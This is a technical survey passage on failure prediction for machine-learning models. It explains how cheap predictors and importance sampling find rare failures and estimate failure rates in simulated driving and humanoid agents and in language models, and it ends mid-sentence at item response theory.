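# Predicting which inputs a deployed model will fail on, and using the predictions to build adversarial tests

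## What it means to predict a model's failures from its inputs

In machine-learning testing, failure prediction means estimating from an input alone how likely a trained model is to get it wrong. Testers do this because running a large model and grading its outputs takes time and money, and because the worst failures can be so rare that a random test set contains none. A second model that is much cheaper to run first scores each candidate input, and the testers then run the large model on the inputs with high scores. If they record how they chose the inputs, they can still estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

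*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a spreadsheet column that holds tens of thousands of dates in mixed formats and time zones. The user converts the first row by hand and leaves the rest to a large language model. The paper studies GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose largest version then cost 6 cents per 750 words. The model converts many rows correctly and gets others wrong. To find out which rows are wrong, the user has to pay for the run and then have someone check the results.

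Zhou and colleagues tried to predict beforehand which inputs a language model would get wrong. They took recorded results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google language models on 119 data-tidying tasks, involving dates, phone numbers, emails and so on. An output counted as right only if it matched the target string exactly. They used simple pattern-matching rules to turn each piece of text in a prompt into 54 yes-or-no properties, such as whether it contains digits or starts with one. They gave these properties, the number of worked examples in the prompt and a few facts about the language model to a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees (100 in this case). The forest learned from whether each output was marked right or wrong, without access to the answers themselves.

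### The terms

The *model under test* is the trained system whose failures the tester wants to predict. An *input*, written $x$, is whatever the tester can set before a run: a prompt, or in a simulator the shape of a race track or the starting pose of a robot. A *failure* is a yes-or-no verdict on what the model then does. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write that verdict as $c(x,Z)$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The $Z$ stands for all the randomness that the tester neither sees nor controls, in the model or in its surroundings. Because of $Z$ the same input can fail on one run and pass on the next, so the thing to predict is a chance:

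$$f_*(x) = \Pr\big(c(x,Z)=1\big).$$

The exact $f_*$ is unknown. A *failure predictor* is a learned function $f(x)$, with values between 0 and 1, that approximates it and takes little compute to evaluate. Uesato and colleagues call theirs an AVF. Language model researchers mostly use the term "assessor", and an assessor usually predicts the probability of success, $1-f(x)$.

A *feature* is a measurable property of the input that the failure predictor receives, and a *cheap feature* is one that takes far fewer resources to compute than running the model under test and grading the result. What counts as cheap therefore depends on the model under test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) includes among its assessors a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters, which takes much less compute to run than a giant model but no less than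 a small one.

The *input distribution*, $P_X$, is the mix of inputs the model receives in ordinary use. The model's failure rate $p$ is the average of $f_*(x)$ over that mix, so the same model has different failure rates on different mixes, and a failure rate means very little without its input distribution. Zhou and colleagues cite results in which the largest GPT-3 tidied data with 56% accuracy when the prompt held one worked example and almost 90% when it held ten.

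Failures can be predicted from inputs only if they cluster in ways a predictor can learn. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found such clusters in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using school maths problems built from templates, with roughly 100,000 variants of each template that differ in names and numbers. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that they ran at low reasoning effort, came from variants in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Two other models' failures formed similar clusters elsewhere. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over repeated runs missed the right answer, which filters out one-off slips, so the failures of single runs are more scattered than these figures suggest. They also left out pairs of template and model with too few failures to analyse.

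### Why random testing is not enough

The obvious way to test a model is to draw inputs at random from $P_X$, run them and count the failures. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs show no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

Suppose a model passes all $n$ runs of a test, and the tester wants to claim that its failure rate is below some small number $\varepsilon$. The test supports this claim only if a model with failure rate $\varepsilon$ would probably have failed at least once. For 95% confidence, the tester needs $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05$, which takes $n \approx 3/\varepsilon$ runs. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore requires ten times as many runs.

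Statisticians in medicine have long used the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that after $n$ operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as $3/n$. Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the rate.

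Learned systems run into this limit even in simulation, where runs are cheap. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling. Their median robot fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester who gives it 300,000 random runs should see two or three falls on average, but the chance of seeing none is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{110{,}000}\right)^{300{,}000} \approx e^{-2.73} \approx 0.065,$$

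or about 6.5%. Roughly one such test in fifteen would end with a spotless record for a robot that does fall. Getting the risk of a miss down to 5% takes about 330,000 runs, and training the robot took only about 275,000. (An appendix to the same paper puts the chance of no failure after $2/p$ runs above 50%. By its own formula the figure is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. The argument survives the slip.)

Measuring a failure rate also takes far more runs than seeing one failure. The relative error of a counted rate shrinks as one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of about 10% needs about 100 failures. Kim and colleagues estimate that this takes ten million runs for a model that fails once in 100,000, and a language model may write pages of reasoning in each. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures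 in 100,000 runs. The 95% interval around that count is wide, from about 3.5 to 16 per 100,000.

Such rates matter because of the scale of use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs on one query in a million will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand queries, but it will occur about a thousand times in a day of a billion queries.

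### Before the answer and after it

Most methods for estimating whether a language model is right need its answer. They use the probability the model assigned to its own words, ask it how sure it is, or sample several answers and measure how well they agree. These confidence scores estimate a different quantity from $f(x)$. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes $P(\text{correct} \mid x)$, which can be estimated before the model starts, from $P(\text{correct} \mid x, z, \hat{y})$, which can be estimated once the model has written its reasoning $z$ and answer $\hat{y}$. The first is an average over everything the model might write in reply to $x$. If the model solves a problem on half its attempts, the best possible $f(x)$ is 0.5, and no improvement to the predictor will separate the correct attempts from the incorrect ones. A score computed after the answer might separate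 them, because it can use the content of each attempt.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, timed before-answer and after-answer prediction on one model, Qwen3-8B. Their before-answer predictor uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model holds at one layer and position, taken at the end of the question. It produced a score in 25 to 44 milliseconds. The after-answer score took 58 to 230 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model to write out a solution. These are waiting times for one question at a time, and they probably overstate how much machine time the before-answer predictor saves, because the same model averaged 0.372 seconds per answer when it ran on faster software with many questions in a batch.

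Scores computed before the model answers are less accurate than scores computed afterwards. Ni and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC rose from 0.785 before the answer to 0.884 after it on maths, and from 0.650 to 0.725 on factual questions. The two predictors were also trained on different labels, so the missing answer may not account for the whole gap.

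Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller gap on their tidying tasks, 0.916 for the random forest against 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence. That comparison probably makes the forest look better than it is. The pooled data include both weak and strong models, and prompts with either no examples or ten. Small models given no examples usually fail, so a predictor can score well on this mix by predicting failure in those cases.

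The timing of the score also determines what work a tester can avoid. A score computed after the model answers can reduce grading, because people need to check only the doubtful answers. Avoiding model runs requires a score computed before the model answers.

Predictors that use a model's hidden states are a borderline case. They need access to the model's internals, and the model has to process the question, but they don't need any of the answer. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) classifies such methods as prediction before the answer. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) likewise let assessors in their benchmark, *PredictaBoard*, use the model's internal activations on the input but not its output. They want to avoid wasted runs, and they argue that a predictor that never receives the answer is harder to fool with a persuasive wrong one. Excluding the output also separates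 failure predictors from verifiers, which check a finished answer. Routers differ from both because they pick a model from a pool and need not estimate any one model's chance of failing.

### What the predictor is for

A failure predictor has three main uses. Uesato and colleagues call one of them failure search. The tester draws a large batch of inputs from $P_X$, runs the model only on the input with the highest $f(x)$, and repeats until the model fails. Developers can then study that failure or train against it.

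The predictions can also be used to estimate the failure rate $p$. The tester draws from an *adversarial test distribution*, which deliberately favours inputs the model is expected to fail on, and then corrects the failure count for that bias. Estimation requires a better predictor than search does. A search succeeds if $f$ is right about one bad region, but an estimate can be badly wrong if $f$ gives low scores to a region where the model does fail. Few tests then come from that region, so the estimated rate is often too low.

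After testing, the predictor can also screen inputs to the deployed model. Zhou and colleagues intended this use. If the forest predicts that GPT-3 will fail on a row, the spreadsheet doesn't send it. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a risky input can go to a more reliable system or to a person. They prefer a car that consistently fails to detect pedestrians at night to one that fails less often overall but in no pattern, because the first car's driver knows when to take over.

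The discussion below covers finding failures and estimating their rate. But refusing and rerouting inputs require the same $f(x)$, and research on both provides useful evidence about which features predict failure on text.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistical half is old. *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (Andral, 2022) finds the method's classical formulation in a paper that Herman Kahn published in June 1949, when physicists were calculating how neutrons and gamma rays weaken in thick shields. Hardly any simulated particles get through such a shield, so importance sampling simulates the paths likely to get through more often than they occur and gives each a smaller weight in the total. Engineers later built the field of rare-event simulation on this and related methods. Subset simulation, for instance, breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger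 ones by defining intermediate stages before failure. Structural engineers also fitted fast approximations to their slow simulations, and the bibliography of *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) lists work on these under the names "response surface" and "meta-model".

Uesato and colleagues applied this to learned agents in 2018. The engineering methods usually rely on a graded signal, such as how close a beam came to breaking, but a test of whether an agent fell gives only a yes or no. They therefore trained the failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fall far more often. This cut the median number of runs needed to find a humanoid's failure about 3,100-fold. They expected the older cross-entropy method, which shifts the test distribution step by step towards the failures seen so far, not to work when only one run in 110,000 fails. Kim and colleagues have since used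 that method on language models, also with yes-or-no verdicts, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing. Their models failed between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 runs, which was often enough for the method to work, and each input was a short list of template values.

The term "assessor" comes from *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022), which criticizes evaluations for reducing thousands of results to one average. The paper proposes training a model, the assessor, on the individual results. The assessor, written $\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$, estimates the probability of result $r$ when a system with profile $\pi$ is given a problem $\mu$. The paper also suggests that every deployed AI system should come with an assessor. Zhou's random forest was an early assessor, built by a group that included some of the same researchers. As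 far as they knew, it was the first for language.

Failures were common in that early test, where the GPT-3 models got about 40% of the items wrong. Uesato's robot fell only once in 110,000 runs, but its input was just a starting pose, which a simulator describes with a short list of numbers.

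## How a learned predictor finds and counts rare failures in simulation

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind developed the first complete version of the method, using one predictor both to search for failures and to estimate their rate. Their results on simulated cars and robots are dated because both agents (trained systems that act step by step) are small by today's standards. But testers still follow the same sequence of steps, and several of the difficulties in applying the method to text arise at steps that were easy in a simulator.

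### Two agents that rarely fail

The first agent drives a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The input $x$ is the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers that set the positions and curvatures of waypoints. A program draws these numbers at random and discards any track that crosses itself. Hitting a wall counts as a failure. Each of the five cars tested had about 270,000 practice runs on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, because this harder practice cut the failure rate roughly twentyfold. The median car still crashed about once in 1,000 runs.

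The second agent is the humanoid that has to stay standing in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Here $x$ is a starting pose. To get realistic poses, the team recorded another trained humanoid, dropped the first ten seconds of each recording and every recording that ended in a fall, and kept about 60 million poses from the rest. This was meant to ensure that a controller could recover from every starting pose. A run fails if the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 metres.

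### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The finished humanoid agent falls so rarely that running it on random inputs produces too few failures to train a classifier to predict them.

Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on records from the agent's own training, which they call a continuation approach. An agent that learns by trial and error fails often early in training. The training log already records where each run started and how it ended, so a tester gets thousands of labelled failures without extra runs. The hope is that the inputs that made the half-trained agent fail are also the ones most likely to make the finished agent fail.

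The network learns to predict failure from the input $x$ and a description of the agent at that point in training, $\theta$. This description consists of how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the trainers had added to the agent's actions to make it try new things. To predict the finished agent's failures, the tester fills in that agent's $\theta$. The team kept only the last 150,000 practice runs for the car and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, because at the very start of training the agent fails whatever the input is.

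Uesato and colleagues explain why this can work with an idealised case in which the chance of failure splits into two factors:

$$f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta).$$

Here $g$ measures how hard the input is and $h$ measures how fragile the agent is. Suppose a half-trained agent is 100 times as fragile as the finished one. It then fails 100 times as often on the same inputs, so the predictor can learn $g$ from a hundredth of the runs. But the finished agent hardly ever fails, so the log contains very little information about its $h$, and the predictor may get that value badly wrong.

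The predictor can overstate every pose's chance of failure by the same factor without affecting the results. Suppose it puts a pose at 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100,000, and is too high by that factor everywhere. The riskiest pose in any batch still ranks highest, so the search runs the same tests. The constant factor also cancels out of the rate estimate, as the formula for the weights below shows. The predictor therefore only needs to get the relative chances of failure right, which is a much weaker requirement than calibration, the match between predicted chances and observed frequencies.

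Real agents don't factorise exactly. More practice might cure falls from a forward lean and leave falls from a twisted stance as common as before, in which case the hard inputs change as training goes on. A network that receives both $x$ and $\theta$ can learn some of this, given enough failures of each kind. It can't learn about a weakness that no earlier version had, and the team say plainly that the approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. (Whether different language models fail on the same inputs is a separate question with its own evidence.)

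For the car, the predictor was a small neural network with four layers of 32 units. For the humanoid, where late failures are scarce, the team used something closer to a lookup. It finds the 32 logged poses most similar to $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{b + \sum_{i:\,y_i=1} w_i}{2b + \sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i=1$ marks a logged fall, the weight $w_i$ is larger the closer pose $i$ is to $x$, and $b$ is a learned constant. When a pose resembles nothing in the log, all the weights are close to zero and the score approaches $b/2b$, or one half. That is an enormous risk for a robot that falls once in 110,000 runs, so unfamiliar poses get tested.

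### Finding a failure

For every run, the search draws a fresh random batch of $n$ inputs (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses) and tests only the one with the highest score under $f$. If the search had the exact $f_*$, it could find a failure fastest by running the single worst input repeatedly. But $f$ is approximate, so the input with the highest score overall may be the one that the predictor is most wrong about.

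The table gives the expected number of runs needed to find one failure. Each cell shows the median over five separately trained agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Agent | Random testing | Replay of training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | no use | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

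Picking one input from $n$ ordinary draws can speed up the search at most $n$-fold, because the chance that the picked input fails can't exceed the sum of the chances for all $n$, which is $np$ on average. With $n = 10{,}000$, the humanoid's predictor achieved a 3,100-fold speedup, which is remarkably close to that limit given that it was trained on other versions of the robot. Batches ten times larger increased the speedup by a median factor of only 2.4, which suggests that the ranking gets less reliable at the very top.

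The predictor reduces search time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of runs. A random search took 2.7 hours to find a car crash and 77 hours to find a humanoid fall, while a search with the predictor took 1.1 minutes and 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for the car and 70 for the humanoid. Including training, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The number of runs matters more if each one needs a physical car and a safety driver, because the runs then account for nearly all of the cost.

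Replay is a simpler alternative that needs no predictor. The tester goes back to the inputs that caused failures during training and runs the finished agent on them, most recent first. For most of the five humanoids, this clearly beat random testing. For one, none of the old failures recurred, and the tester had to fall back on random draws. An agent can learn to handle the particular inputs it practised on and still keep the underlying weakness. Replay had few usable inputs for the car, because it had practised on harder tracks. Fewer than 20 of those tracks could occur in the test distribution, and the car passed them all.

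Uesato and colleagues chose the predictor's settings using held-out data from the training log, without ever looking at how well the search went. A tester with a new agent would have to do the same.

### From a search to a rate

A failure rate of one in 33 among the selected poses gives almost no information about the failure rate in ordinary use, because those poses are far from typical. To recover the ordinary failure rate $p$, the tester has to know how much more often each input appears in the test than in ordinary use.

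Write $p_X(x)$ for the density of the input distribution and $q(x)$ for the density of the adversarial test distribution. Each test gets an importance weight

$$W(x) = \frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)},$$

so an input that turns up ten times too often counts for a tenth. The estimate is the average of the weighted failures over $n$ runs:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W(X_t)\,c(X_t,Z_t).$$

On average this gives the right answer, since the density $q$ cancels:

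$$\mathbb{E}_q[W c] = \int \frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int p_X(x)\,f_*(x)\,dx = p.$$

Even with a poor predictor, the estimate is unbiased as long as the test can sample every input on which the agent might fail. But a poor predictor can make the estimate very noisy.

The next job is to choose the $q$ that gives the least noise. Because $c$ is 0 or 1, the variance of a single weighted result is $M(q) - p^2$, where

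$$M(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[W^2 c] = \int \frac{p_X(x)^2 f_*(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

Only $M(q)$ depends on the choice. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a floor under it:

$$\left(\int p_X\sqrt{f_*}\,dx\right)^2 = \left(\int \frac{p_X\sqrt{f_*}}{\sqrt q}\,\sqrt q\,dx\right)^2 \le M(q)\int q\,dx = M(q).$$

The two sides are equal exactly when $q$ is proportional to $p_X\sqrt{f_*}$. So the best test distribution samples each input in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its chance of failing.

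The square root comes from $Z$, the randomness that the tester doesn't control. If every input either always failed or never did, $f_*$ would be 0 or 1 and taking its root would change nothing. (The team call the case where $c$ isn't a yes-or-no result an open question. The same inequality settles it, with the average of $c^2$ at $x$ in place of $f_*(x)$, and *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) had already treated simulators with random outputs of that general kind.)

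A small example shows how much the square root matters. Suppose 10% of tracks are hard and the other 90% are easy, and the car crashes on 4% of its runs on hard tracks and 0.01% of its runs on easy ones. The true failure rate is $0.1\times0.04 + 0.9\times0.0001 = 0.00409$, or about 0.41%. Under the square-root rule, hard tracks get a score of $0.1\times\sqrt{0.04}=0.02$ and easy ones get $0.9\times\sqrt{0.0001}=0.009$, so hard tracks get $0.02/0.029$, or 69%, of the tests. The last column of the table below shows how many runs it takes to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true rate.

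| Tests drawn in proportion to | Share on hard tracks | Weight of a crash on a hard track | Weight of a crash on an easy track | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural frequency | 10% | 1 | 1 | 24,000 |
| natural frequency × $\sqrt{f}$ | 69% | 0.145 | 2.9 | 4,900 |
| natural frequency × $f$ | 98% | 0.10 | 41 | 24,000 |

The last row looks like a mistake but isn't. Following the predicted risk in full brings no improvement over random testing. Nearly all the tests go to hard tracks, and on the rare occasion that the car crashes on an easy one, that single crash counts 400 times as much as a crash on a hard track. Nor is it a quirk of these numbers. If the test distribution is proportional to $p_X f^{\alpha}$ and the predictor is exactly right, then

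$$M = \int p_X f^{\alpha}\,dx \int p_X f^{1-\alpha}\,dx,$$

which has the same value at $\alpha=1$ as at $\alpha=0$, as long as no input is perfectly safe. The best value lies halfway between them.

Uesato and colleagues draw from this distribution by rejection sampling. The tester draws an ordinary input, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draws again. In the example, a hard track is kept with probability 0.2 and an easy one with probability 0.01. The tester keeps about one draw in 34, but the rejected draws add little compute because each requires only one evaluation of the predictor.

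The weight of an accepted input is then

$$W(x) = \frac{\int p_X\sqrt{f}\,dx}{\sqrt{f(x)}}.$$

The tester estimates the numerator by averaging $\sqrt f$ over a very large batch of ordinary draws, again without running the agent. The overall scale of the predictions doesn't affect the weight. If every score were four times too high, the numerator and denominator would both double.

Since the real predictor $f$ is only an approximation, the team replaced the square root with an adjustable power, $f^{\alpha}$. They suggest that $\alpha$ above 1/2 may work better when $f$ overestimates the risk, and $\alpha$ below 1/2 when $f$ underestimates it.

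### How much testing the estimator saved

The team compared how many runs each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. They knew the true rates from 5 million random runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. The car needed 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 without it, a 14-fold reduction. The humanoid needed 15,000 with it and 510,000 without it, a 34-fold reduction. A factor of three is a generous target, but the results were similar for other targets.

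These gains are far smaller than the 3,100-fold speed-up in search, because estimating how often the agent fails requires continuing to test every region where it might fail. For the humanoid, though, the saving made the test practical, since random testing would have taken nearly twice as many runs as training the agent.

The same estimator can also choose between agents. The team took 50 versions of the humanoid, evenly spaced over training after the early period of poor performance, and tried to pick the most reliable. By the end, random testing had found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it could only choose among those 36 at random. The predictor-guided estimator quickly identified the unreliable versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable as random testing's choice. Taking the last version would have been a poor rule, because reliability rose and fell during training.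 Checking these results took 8 million further runs, or 231 days of processor time.

### When the predictor calls a dangerous input safe

The estimate is right on average over repeated tests, but a tester runs only one. Suppose that in the example above, 1% of all tracks contain a chicane on which the car crashes 20% of the time, and the predictor scores these tracks at 0.01% like the other easy ones. The true failure rate is then 0.61%, and a third of it comes from chicanes. The square-root rule assigns only about 3 of every 1,000 runs to these tracks, while random testing would assign 10. A test of 1,000 runs has a 50% chance of containing no chicane crash, in which case the estimate comes out near 0.41%. Each chicane crash that does occur adds 0.29 percentage points to the estimate.

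In the first case the tester has no warning, because the usual error bars come from the spread of the observed results, and a failure that never appeared doesn't affect that spread.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give several reasons not to worry too much about it. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. The lookup for the humanoid gives unfamiliar poses high scores. A tester can also run random tests alongside the guided ones, report the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures, and report the guided estimate otherwise. This requires at most twice as many runs as random testing alone. It would catch the chicanes, since 1,000 random runs should produce about six crashes. It gives much less protection when failures are very rare, because the random runs will then usually find no failures to check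 the guided estimate against.

The paper's best evidence that the predictor doesn't overlook a large share of failures is that the guided estimates quickly settled on the true failure rates for both agents. But confirming this took millions of random runs, and a tester who could do that many wouldn't need the method.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a later paper by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), builds the protection into the test distribution. It uses a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share $\lambda$ of the tests are ordinary random draws and the rest follow the predictor. The mixture's density is at least $\lambda p_X(x)$ everywhere, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. If half of the tests in the chicane example were ordinary draws, the chance of missing every chicane crash in 1,000 runs would fall from 50% to 26%. The cap on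 the weights also let Dietrich and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of runs. In a simple simulation of one car braking behind another, that bound approached the true rate faster than the standard bound from random tests.

### Later tests on cars and robots

Other groups have since tried the idea on new agents, with more modest results. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) reimplemented the Uesato search as a baseline and ran it on a car that parks itself, a walking humanoid and a car that follows a generated road. They simplified the predictor by giving it only the input, without the stage of training. Out of 100 tests, the search found on average 13 failures in parking, 1 with the humanoid and 5 in driving, while random testing found about 1 in each. Training failures therefore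 help predict where the finished agent will fail, but the gain over random testing was at most 13-fold, and for the humanoid it was too small to show in the rounded averages.

Oddly, the humanoid's predictor was the best of the three by the usual measures. On held-out entries from the training log, it caught 48% of the failures, and 62% of its alarms were correct, compared with 17% and 24% for the parking car's predictor. A likely reason for the mismatch is that these entries came from almost all of training, including the early stages, so the scores reflect how well the predictor recognised falls by weak humanoids rather than by the finished one.

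Biagiola and Tonella found more failures by changing the search. Their tool, Indago, starts from inputs that caused failures in training and changes them step by step to raise the predicted risk. Its most productive variant found 27, 4 and 42 failures per 100 tests. But inputs made this way no longer come from a distribution with a known density, so the tester can't compute the importance weights needed to estimate a failure rate.

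They tested replay again, and its results were erratic. In parking it found 31 failures per 100 tests, more than any variant of Indago. On a second set of agents, trained in simpler surroundings to make old failures less likely to recur, it found one or two.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many logged failures still apply to the finished agent. They ran the final agent on most of the inputs recorded in training logs for the same three tasks. By their counts, it now passed on roughly 60% of the recorded failures in parking and with the humanoid, and on nearly 40% in driving. It also failed on some inputs that had been recorded as passes. For the humanoid, the two kinds of change were almost equal in number (439 and 406), which looks more like chance variation between single runs than an improvement in the agent.

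A predictor trained on these old labels can still rank inputs usefully. Xu and colleagues tested a plain Indago-type network against the final agent's results, and it reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. On parking spaces absent from the log, its AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than chance.

Their own predictor uses more of the log by learning how each practice run unfolded, moment by moment. For a new input, it generates a set of possible runs and computes how likely they are to end in failure. This raised the AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.83, and to 0.63 on the unfamiliar parking spaces. When the researchers ranked 3,000 random inputs and ran the top 50, the average of ten such predictors found 6.6 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving, compared with 2.7, 14.3 and 6.4 for ten plain networks. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and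 driving and no more than four with the humanoid.

All of these agents are far less reliable than the 2018 humanoid. They fail on roughly one in a hundred random inputs, or more, so a search can find their failures at most about 100 times faster than random testing. The later tests support the claim that weaker versions of an agent reveal where the finished one is weak, but they don't show whether a 3,100-fold gain is typical for failures as rare as one in 110,000.

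A search for the highest predicted risk tends to find the same failure repeatedly, which counting runs per failure does not reveal. In one of the driving experiments by Xu and colleagues, 33 of about 37 failures were exact copies of logged ones. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, changed the Indago search to also favor tests that differed from those it had already chosen. It then found up to 83% more distinct kinds of failure in driving and 40% more in parking.

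Testers of commercial vehicles often have no training log to learn from, so some use a different system as a stand-in. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) estimates crash rates by importance sampling, and uses a model of human driving in place of the automated car to predict which manoeuvres by other drivers are dangerous. This requires a much stronger assumption that the two systems' failures are related than using earlier versions of the same agent does. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, treat the gap between the stand-in and the real agent as the main problem. They train a predictor on the stand-in, then correct it with each batch of real results. They also keep a share of ordinary random draws throughout, so that every failing input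 can still be found.

A tester can do without related agents if the simulator provides a graded signal. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding noise to its perception of a vehicle cutting in ahead. The truck never collided in 2,000 random simulations, which took 26 hours. The researchers then trained two search methods on 1,000 simulations each, using the smallest distance between the vehicles as the signal. In 300 further simulations, one method caused a collision 95% of the time and the other 3%. The method that caused fewer collisions is arguably more informative, because its noise was about as probable as the noise in the random tests, while the other method relied on much less likely noise patterns.

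All these tests use compact inputs. A track or a pose is a list of 12 to 47 numbers, and lists with similar numbers describe similar situations, so a small network can generalise from a few hundred failures. Even in driving, inputs aren't always this compact. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, already use related rare-event methods and named scenarios with too many dimensions as a key limitation.

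## Collecting the failures a predictor learns from

The simulated agents' training logs already contained thousands of labelled failures. People who test a language model rarely have such a log, because they usually receive only the finished model. They have to run it on many inputs and grade the answers, or use someone else's results from testing other models.

Collecting labels can take a lot of compute. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, give an example for language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps. If one run uses 100,000 input tokens (words or parts of words), ten graded runs on each of 100 tasks use 100 million.

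### What to record about each input

The simplest label is one graded answer, pass or fail. A tester can also ask for several answers to the same input and record the share that are right. If $r_k$ is 1 when the $k$-th answer is right and 0 otherwise, the measured success rate over $K$ tries is

$$\hat s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k .$$

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers per prompt from small Qwen models but only five from the larger gpt-oss-20b, because it takes more compute to run. Five answers give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate on a prompt. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five answers, compared with 7 with 50.

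Several tries can also be reduced to a single pass or fail, and the choice of rule matters a lot. For example, a model might get an input right on 60% of tries when only one wrong answer is possible.

| Rule for a pass | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| one try is right | 60% |
| most of five tries are right | 68% |
| at least one of five tries is right | 99% |
| all five tries are right | 8% |

The sensible rule is the one that matches how the deployed system works. The third rule suits a coding tool that writes five programs and keeps one that passes the tests, while the first suits a system that answers a customer's question once.

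Lugoloobi and colleagues compared two of these labels by training simple predictors on the models' hidden states. One label came from the majority vote of five tries, and the other from a single "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the greedy label was easier to predict, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.76. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the majority vote was much easier, at 0.85 against 0.68, and for a third model there was almost no difference. Only one of the three models fits the paper's conclusion that greedy labels are generally more predictable.

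They also tried human difficulty as a label, using about 4,000 competition maths problems with scores calibrated on school students' results. Their predictors achieved rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human scores (1 would be a perfect ordering), but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. Noise probably explains some of this gap, since the human scores draw on many students, while gpt-oss-20b's success rates come from five tries at each problem. Although the human scores were easier to predict, they were worse at predicting gpt-oss-20b's failures than a predictor trained on the model's own results.

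A tester with a budget of 5,000 runs could label 5,000 inputs once or 1,000 inputs five times. Suppose the aim is to learn how often the model fails on one kind of input. With $m$ inputs of that kind and $K$ tries on each, the variance of the measured average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mK},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation in failure chance between inputs and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variation between runs of the same input. The budget fixes $mK$, so the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when every run goes to a new input. For training, then, single tries on many inputs are usually the better buy. The exception is when new inputs are expensive to write or to supply with a correct answer.

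### One difficulty number per item

If many models have attempted the same items, a tester can combine all their results into one difficulty number per item. The method, item response theory, comes from psychometrics. Its one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives each model $a$ an ability $\theta_a$ and each item $t$ a difficulty $\beta_t$, and sets

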